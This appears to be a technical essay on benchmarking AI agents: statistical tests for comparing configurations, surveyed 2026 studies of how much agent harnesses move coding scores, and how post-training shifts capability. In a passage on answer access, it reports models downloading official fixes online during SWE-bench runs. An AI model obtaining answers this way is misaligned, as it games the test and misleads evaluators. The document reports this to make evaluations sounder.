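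If each configuration has several runs, the tester averages each configuration's outcomes on each task, then subtracts one average from the other to get the task differences d₁ to dₙ, with mean d̄. The standard error of d̄ is √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]. Miller warns against treating ten attempts at each of 100 tasks as 1,000 independent tasks. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models scoring near 50%, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single answers. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

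Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the totals. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, the two are 4.7 and 4.9 points. For two systems that each solve about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, the rule gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points in single runs is inconclusive.

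### How many tasks a test needs

The statistical power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80%. For that power and a 5% significance level, Miller's formula for the number of tasks is approximately

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts each configuration makes at each task. The σ² terms are the variances between repeated attempts at the same task, and ω² measures how much the true difference between A and B varies from task to task. More attempts per task reduce the contribution of the σ² terms but do not change ω².

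With one attempt each, the terms in brackets come to about 0.22 in the example. Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 480 tasks. With 100 tasks, only a difference of about 13 points can be reliably detected. If B really were 6 points better, a 100-task test would miss it about three times in four, so the p-value of 0.29 gives very little evidence about whether B is an improvement.

The test can be useless on very small task sets. Five disagreements can't reach significance even if they all go the same way, because p would be 2/32, or 0.06. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a study of seven models that uses reruns as its baseline, Liu and Han (2026) calculated that their runs disagreed too rarely for a comparison of two single runs on 45 tasks to reach 80% power, whatever the size of the difference.

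Reruns help most when the tester can't get more tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with their median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each configuration, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. That many runs is enough to show that one configuration does better on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would do better on a new set of tasks.

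### Related tasks and repeated comparisons

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, which often isn't true. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 problems in each of ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in English will probably fail it in French too. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error 1.88 times as large for an Anthropic model, so the 2,500 questions carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

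The remedy is to add up the deviations within each group of related tasks before squaring them:

clustered standard error = √[Σ over groups (Σ within group (dᵢ − d̄))²] / n

If the differences between A and B move together across tasks within a group, the inner sum grows and so does the error. SWE-bench tasks from the same software project, or levels of the same ARC-AGI-3 game, are natural groups. The ordinary McNemar test doesn't correct for grouping, so using it on strongly related tasks will lead to too many differences being counted as real.

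Testing many changes also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 useless changes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For three comparisons with p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first comparison counts as significant.

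If a developer picks the best of 20 versions of a prompt, that version's score is probably too high, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Holm's method doesn't correct this, since it leaves the estimated size of an effect unchanged. Testing the chosen version on new tasks gives a fairer estimate.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

In the example, the p-value of 0.29 does not show that A and B perform equally well, because the confidence interval includes a 15-point advantage for B. A developer who wanted to show that a cheaper configuration was just as good might still make that claim, and a smaller test would make a result of "no significant difference" easier to get.

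To support a claim of equality, the tester must first choose a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The usual procedure then runs two tests, one in each direction, of whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to +14 points, so the data don't establish equality within 5 points. If A and B were equal and disagreed on 22% of tasks, showing this with 80% power would take about 750 tasks for a margin of 5 points and about 4,700 for a margin of 2.

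A difference can also be both statistically significant and practically equivalent to zero. If the margin is 2 points, an interval from +0.3 to +1.7 points shows a real improvement that is too small to matter.

Knopov and Shvai reanalysed a comparison of two training methods whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only two training runs per method, the test couldn't establish that the methods were equal to within 0.01. They found that a test with two runs per method would establish this only about 3% of the time, and that an 80% chance of doing so would take 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical. Fine-tuning has the same problem, because training the same model again with a different random seed produces different weights. A tester therefore needs several separately trained models from each fine-tuning method to claim that one method is better,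 but can compare two particular releases just by running them repeatedly.

Poor record-keeping can also weaken a claim of equivalence. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points from three runs at temperature 0, but acknowledges that these runs weren't independent samples. A paired test on 5,000 individual results would have been stronger and required no new model calls, but it was impossible because the researchers hadn't linked each task's results across conditions.

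### When the effect depends on the model

Even a well-measured harness effect may hold for only one model. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The runs by Bjarnason and colleagues contain a striking case. These are the average scores at each model's recommended temperature in nano-agent, a minimal harness that they wrote, and in the more elaborate R2E-Gym:

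| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% | +3.0 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% | −28.6 |

Switching to R2E-Gym raised DeepSWE-preview's score by 3.0 points and lowered Devstral-2's by 28.6, so the interaction is 3.0 − (−28.6), or 31.6 points. Its standard error across the reruns is about 0.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation on these tasks. The average effect of the switch, a loss of 12.8 points, describes neither model. DeepSWE-preview had trained in R2E-Gym, which may be why the switch helped it, but the experiment doesn't explain why Devstral-2 did so badly there.

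Showing that a change helps one model more than another (an interaction) requires testing the difference between their gains. Suppose a new harness adds 6 points to one model and 3 to another, each with a standard error of 2.5. The first gain is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5 (if the errors are independent), which isn't good evidence that the harness helps one model more. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many tasks as detecting an effect of the same size on one model.

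Scores near 100% can also create an apparent interaction. A harness that triples the odds of success for two models could raise one from 50% to 75% and the other from 90% to 96%, gains of 25 and 6 points.

The same reasoning applies when a company changes the weights and the harness together. Suppose the old product scores 50%, the new weights alone raise this to 53%, the new harness alone raises it to 52%, and the two together raise it to 65%. The separate gains add up to 5 points, and the other 10 come from the combination. There is no single correct way to divide those 10 points between the fine-tuning and the harness, and a tester who ran only the old and new products would see only the total gain of 15 points.

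### A protocol for testing a changed configuration

1. Before the main test, write down what has changed, which comparisons to make, the smallest difference worth detecting and the margin for calling two results equal. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), for example, fixed its detection rule and a 5-point margin in advance.
2. Run the old configuration twice on a sample of tasks to see how often its outcomes change by themselves. Use this to estimate how many tasks and reruns the test needs.
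3. Match the memory, processor and time limits, the model's host and the version of the benchmark. Alternate between old and new runs so that both face the same server conditions.
4. Run both configurations on the same tasks, with reruns of each. Save every outcome under its task's name, and decide in advance how to count infrastructure failures.
5. For single runs, use McNemar's test. For several runs, average by task and calculate a paired interval. Group related tasks, and apply Holm's correction if there are several comparisons.
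6. Report the difference with its interval, and state whether the data show a difference, show equality within the margin, or leave the question open.
7. If the new configuration was the best of many attempts, test it again on fresh tasks. Before claiming that a harness helps models in general, repeat the comparison with other models and estimate the interaction.

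## How much does changing the harness usually move a score?

Published estimates of the effect of a harness range from almost nothing to more than 50 points. Nearly all are from 2026, and most concern agents that write or repair software. When both harnesses work properly and the model's context window is large enough for the conversation, swapping one for the other usually moves the score by less than 5 points. Some larger effects persist over repeated runs, but many of the largest have a specific cause, such as a harness that loses the model's answers.

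### Evidence for large effects

In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of agent results that records both accuracy and cost. The benchmarks cover software repair, web browsing, scientific programming and other work. HAL typically runs each model in two harnesses, a general-purpose one and one written for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

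They also asked whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation in results. They converted each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that a point gained near 100% counts for more than a point gained near 50%. A regression on the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost explained about 52% of the variance. Adding the identity of the harness to this regression improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

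This result is about value for money more than about scores. Suppose two harnesses bring a model to 60%, one for $1 and the other for $100. The choice of harness doesn't affect the score here, but a regression that holds cost fixed will show a large advantage for the cheap harness. Holding cost fixed also hides part of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results depend on the baseline, HAL's generalist harness, and that the specialised harnesses may fit their own benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere.

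Some gaps in raw scores are also large, including several collected in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). On HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34% in a generalist harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Six leading models in the standardised harness differed by only 4.9 points, about half the 9.5-point gap between Opus 4.5's two scores.

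SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the 9.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance. But the two scores come from a web page by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, and they aren't a controlled comparison. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that public harnesses differ in many ways at once, and that different teams with different budgets built them.

They therefore ran their own experiment, with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Moving from the barest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed them by 2.5 to 5 points. However, they had picked models that scored nearly the same on a public leaderboard, which keeps the differences between models small. Their barest harness also could not shorten a long history and had no procedure for retrying after an error.

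*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. It tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, on 350 software repair tasks with two different adapters and the same model, GLM 5.1. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%, and other papers quote those figures.) With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file with a strict format. In 69.1% of tasks the patch could not be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch, and fewer than 1.5% failed. The 52-point gap therefore mostly reflects how many answers reached the marking software in a usable form.

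Zheng and colleagues then ran seven harnesses with the full adapter, again three times each. The last column of this table leaves out GenericAgent (a harness designed to use few tokens) and a variant of it produced by an automated search.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Gap among the other five harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 | 10.3 |
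| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 | 5.6 |

The last column probably understates how much harnesses differ, because dropping the worst entry always shrinks a range. Still, GenericAgent came last with all three models, and it and its variant account for more than half of the 24-point gap. It was also by far the cheapest harness. Running all the tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $12 in GenericAgent and $36 in Hermes Agent, the highest-scoring harness.

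### Evidence for small effects

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 between 38% and 46%. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap ran from 0 to 18 points, while the intervals for all the other gaps extended well to both sides of zero. These figures are rough because each configuration was run only once and each task counts for 2 points. The paper's breakdown of failures also lists up to two fewer solved tasks per configuration than its pass rates imply.

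Vats and Golev found a much larger difference in token use. The OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness. It didn't take many more turns, so the extra tokens came from the text it sent with each turn, though differences in how the two harnesses count tokens may also contribute.

Liu and Han offer the best evidence that swapping harnesses changes scores little, because they compared each swap with a rerun of the same configuration. They used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three harnesses that developers work with every day. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens its history. They ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on up to 445 of the remaining tasks.

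Two runs of the same configuration typically disagreed on 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Two runs of the same model in different harnesses also disagreed on 13%, while two different models in the same harness disagreed on 26%. If each harness had its own strengths, then when only one of two harnesses solved a task in the first run, the same harness should tend to be the one that solved it in the second. Liu and Han found 12 tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both runs, and the same harness succeeded both times on only 5 of them.

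The larger set of tasks allows more precise estimates. Three pairs of harnesses and four models give twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the whole 90% interval for the difference in score lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. These two harnesses have very little in common, though. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with each step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

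The four comparisons without a 5-point limit all involve OpenCode and one of two Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Liu and Han traced much of this gap to a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks lifted OpenCode from 86 to 99 successes in 146 attempts. This gain fits the explanation but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.076).

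Costs again varied more than scores, though less than in Vats and Golev's study. At list prices, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but less than 10% more with Claude Opus 5.5. The harness with the shortest instructions wasn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it took an average of 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and each step resends the whole history.

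Liu and Han also found little difference on other kinds of work, such as spreadsheets and data analysis, but they tested these mainly with one model. They cut off internet access, so their tests couldn't measure any advantage from a harness's web search. And for a single model, one run on 445 tasks can't reliably detect a difference of less than about 5 points.

METR reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the agent's chance of completing it falls below a set level, usually 50%. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with two general harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has other copies of the model rate them, and carries out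 the best.

METR then bootstrapped its results, resampling them at random many times to see how often each harness would come out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were almost even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leans against Codex, but not significantly.

Neither result shows that the harnesses are equal. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the METR harness that seemed to suit its model. Both products are built mainly for working with a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation, since giving Claude Code four times as many hardly changed its estimated time horizon.

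### Why the studies disagree

How much a score moves depends a lot on the quality of the baseline. The minimal OpenClaw adapter spoiled most of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34-point gap is relative to HAL's generalist harness, which makes the model take every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues remark that many harnesses would look amazing against a baseline with no tools. By contrast, Liu and Han, as well as METR, compared elaborate harnesses with simple ones that worked.

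A strong model seems to need only a simple harness for this kind of task. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task.

Some harness comparisons may also measure access to the answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, so the real fixes are online. In Liu and Han's early runs, before they cut off the internet, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments contained the project's later history, including the fix. Removing that history lowered Opus 4.7's score by 8 points. A harness that makes searching easier can therefore raise a model's score without helping it write better software.

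Memory is another important cause. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One kept the full history in view and ended the attempt when the history filled the model's context window, the amount of text that the model can read at once. The other shortened older tool results as the window filled, kept the four newest in full, and warned the model when it was repeating a failed step. Here are the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with three window sizes:

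| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | +17.2 (10.7 to 23.7) |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | +6.5 (0.6 to 13.0) |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) |

With the smallest context window, the better configuration recovered about half of the 59 tasks that the model had lost by running out of space. It also let the model take about twice as many turns, because its attempts didn't end as early. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of attempts ran out of space and the advantage disappeared. Lewis ran each task once per configuration and tested the package as a whole, so it isn't clear how much the warnings contributed.

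*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 176 combinations of settings, supports this explanation. Managing the history helped more as the context window shrank, mostly by keeping attempts from running out of space. This could also explain why Liu and Han saw so little difference. With one model, mini-SWE-agent ran out of space on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, but the other harnesses failed most of those tasks anyway.

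Shortening the history can also lower scores. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added history compression to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a whole program that behaves like a reference copy. Compression cut the text sent to the model by more than half, but two strong models scored 4.9 and 3.9 points lower, probably because it removed requirements that they needed later.

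Single runs and the selection of extreme cases make harness effects look larger. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs no difference was significant. Comparing the best and worst of many harnesses also exaggerates the effect. With the rerun variation that Bjarnason and colleagues typically found, seven equally good harnesses run once each will differ by about 4 points from best to worst.

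A model's score can also depend on which harness it was trained in. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while base models varied much less. Gundlach and colleagues suspect a similar effect in Claude models, because they did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. But METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5, and Liu and Han found none for Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. It solved 36 or 37 of them in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. If developers train their best models in many harnesses, that could explain why those models' scores change so little between them.

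This doesn't account for every large gap. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in four harnesses, with four attempts at every task. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, MiniMax M3 averaged 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview stayed between 31% and 36% in all four harnesses. A 32-point gap that holds over four attempts per task is a real effect, but it is specific to MiniMax M3 in these harnesses.

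The gaps were even wider on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex and 12.7% in a harness called Pi, and Codex was also the best harness for the other three models. Memory could explain these gaps, as it did the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but the experiment didn't separate Codex's handling of the history from its other features.

In one of the strangest results, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode but only 12 in both Codex and Pi on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days. Nearly all its attempts in Codex and Pi ended normally. In 40.5% of the Pi attempts, the model stated a next action in its reasoning but then returned an empty reply. Those attempts scored almost the same as the other Pi attempts, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

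### Do stronger models gain less?

If capable models can manage with a bare command line, the harness effect should shrink as models improve. Hu and colleagues tested this by running ten models, five from Qwen and five from DeepSeek, in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Public results on SWE-bench Verified show the same trend. The OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

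The decline in the Qwen models is weak evidence. If the two harnesses disagreed on about 15% of the tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points for each gap and about 3.2 points for the 3.3-point fall between the gaps. The DeepSeek models also followed a different pattern, in which OpenCode helped the models in the middle but did little for the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and raised the strongest model's score by only 0.6 points.

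On harder and less familiar work, the trend reversed. In a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models reliably benefited from OpenCode. On the full set of 200, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On GitTaskBench, where a model must use existing software to complete varied tasks, OpenCode also helped only fairly strong models. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may also have been trained specifically on SWE-bench-style repairs, which would make them less dependent on a harness for that work.

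Tests of the harness's individual components suggest what helped the stronger models. Tools for reading, writing and finding files added 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points. Helpers with general roles, such as software architect, lowered the score. The helpers with specific jobs also made the amount of testing more sensible. In one task, mini-SWE-agent tried out the reference program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the harness with all the components tried it 43 times and passed 68%.

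Other results also suggest that a model can be too weak to benefit. In Lewis's tests with the smallest window, Nemotron had the lowest score of four models and gained the least from the better configuration, rising from 16 solved tasks to 25. Devstral rose from 22 to 53. On ARC-AGI-3, the stronger GPT-6 Astra gained more from memory features than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two models were tested on different sets of games.

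The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) takes the opposite view. It uses results that the company Ramp published for 13 models, each tested in its developer's own harness and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. A general index of model intelligence explained about 30% of the variation in these losses (p = 0.051). But Muse Wonder, with almost the same index score as Terra, lost only 0.8 points. The company that trained a model and the harness it was trained in may matter as much as the model's strength.

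Most of these results fit a pattern in which a harness helps most when a task is just out of the model's reach without it, and helps little when the model would succeed anyway or can't use the extra tools. If this pattern holds, the gains on any one benchmark should eventually shrink as models improve, while gains appear on harder benchmarks. No study has yet tested this on a wide range of difficulties with enough reruns to be sure.

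### When model rankings reverse

Whether a harness can change the order of two models depends mostly on how far apart their scores are. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first, GLM 5.1 second and Qwen 3.6-flash third in all seven harnesses, with at least 6 points between neighbouring models each time. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses. It solved at least 36 of the 45 hard tasks in each, and no other model solved more than 27.

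Models with similar scores easily change order when the harness changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report six reversals in nine comparisons among their three models. That is not far above the 4.5 expected if the models were equally good and chance alone decided their order in each harness. Some of the reversals also depend on a half-point lead, which is one attempt in 200.

Reversals are more convincing when the models react very differently to the same harnesses. In *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 5.6 points in Codex and lost to it by 30.6 in OpenCode. Liu and Han's results include a smaller reversal, from two runs of each configuration on the 45 hard tasks. HY4-Preview was 10 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent and 10 points behind it in OpenCode. With so few tasks, this could partly be luck.

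HAL shows that the risk of a harness change reordering the models varies between benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the models stayed in largely the same order in both harnesses. On GAIA, which asks questions that require searching and using tools, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% under random shuffling. On CORE-Bench Hard, the models that did best in one harness tended to do worse in the other.

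Whether harnesses matter more than models also depends on which ones are compared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found larger differences between harnesses than between models, but they had chosen three evenly matched models. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, models differed by 18 to 33 points within a single harness, while harnesses differed by 10 to 24 points with a single model. Liu and Han cite a similar result from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which twelve models spanned 16.8 points in one harness and five harnesses spanned 4.9 points with one model. A buyer choosing between leading models from the same month might therefore gain more from trying a second harness, while someone using a much weaker model would probably gain more from replacing it.

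## How far do models built on the same pretrained model diverge?

Swapping one working harness for another usually changes a coding agent's score by a few points. Post-training has changed scores much more, but the gains vary too much between tasks to summarize with one number.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2024, METR compared the effects of post-training and harness improvements. It first ran the pretrained version of GPT-4 and the versions that OpenAI released in March and June 2023 in a simple harness with only a command line and a Python interpreter. It then improved the harness for the June version in three steps. First, METR switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests. Second, it added tools for editing files, browsing the web and structuring the model's reasoning. Third, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model pick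 one. This last change went beyond the harness, because the second model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The 195 tasks came from 12 families, which included repairing a broken server, cloning a simple web game, answering hard science questions with web access and making rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the total score. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had stopped rising.

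The pretrained model succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June version on 30%, a gain of 26 points based on unrounded scores. METR's own improvements then raised the June version to 38%. METR gives a margin of ±6 points for each of the June version's scores, and reports that the 8-point gain is not statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about zero to 16 points for that gain. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness made about as much difference as OpenAI's post-training.

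METR lists several reasons why these figures could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so 5% probably understates what that model could do. It also left out some task families on which a trial agent never succeeded, which concentrated the test on tasks of medium difficulty, where differences between agents look largest. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. Better access and more effort might have produced a gain of more than 8 points.

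The order of the changes matters too. METR measured the effect of post-training in the simplest harness, and the effect of the harness on a model that was already post-trained. It didn't run the pretrained model in the full harness. The extra tools might have helped that model a great deal, or it might have been unable to use them, so we can't tell from this experiment how the two kinds of improvement combine.

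The result also depends on the kind of task. On Ye and colleagues' short language tests, the GPT-3.5 base model sometimes did better than its post-trained versions. An agent has to issue a series of well-formed commands and react to their output, which is much less like continuing web text.

### Models with the same pretraining loss

GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have since found ways to get much more out of post-training. Some newer evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers rarely publish this loss, but OpenAI did so in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer followed less than two weeks later. His paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gave the losses of Anthropic's models and compared them with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index,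 which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining and has no effect on the pretraining loss. If two models have the same loss and very different index scores, most of the difference probably arose later. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's post, gives these values from its charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
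|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Claude losses can't be compared with the OpenAI ones. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

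Index points have no natural meaning, but they can be roughly converted to METR's time horizon. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks about four times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could, and o3 could handle tasks about twenty times as long as GPT-4o could. Anthropic's version of the index may not follow Epoch's scale exactly, but the two agree fairly well where they overlap. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, the latter about 2 points below Anthropic's figure.

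Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a pretrained network. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) points out that OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Two different networks could predict that code equally well and still differ in how much they know about medicine, for example. There is some separate evidence for the Claude models. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said after the release of Claude 3.7 that "most of the improvements" in 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, and that a bigger base model was still on its way. He said "most", so other changes may also have contributed.

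The index also reflects how the models were run. o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer and GPT-4o doesn't, so part of their lead comes from using more computation on each question. This is hard to separate from the effect of training, because they learned to use the extra computation well in training. According to 机器之心, Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones, which makes comparisons between the two companies less reliable than comparisons within one.

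Post-training seems to have mattered more than a better pretrained model in GPT-4.5's case. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, but scored 12 points lower on the index. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods used to train reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch calls this a rough figure that rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

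The score gaps are smaller among Anthropic's newest models. Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 with a loss of 0.248, and Fable 5 scored 169.9 with a loss of 0.250. An internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237) but scored 3.6 points lower. It also scored slightly below Opus 5.5, which had a higher loss. These models appeared within a few months of each other, while GPT-4o and o3 were almost a year apart, so post-training methods had less time to change.

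### Three models from DeepSeek-V3-Base

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company has published scores for several models it trained from one known pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-V3 is the ordinary chat model, made with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero and R1 are reasoning models.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reply followed a simple layout, with the reasoning before the answer. R1-Zero learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

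R1's training was longer. DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on a larger collection that also covered writing and general questions. Finally, it applied more reinforcement learning, this time rewarding helpful and harmless replies as well as correct ones. DeepSeek estimates that making both reasoning models from the pretrained one cost $294,000 at GPU rental prices.

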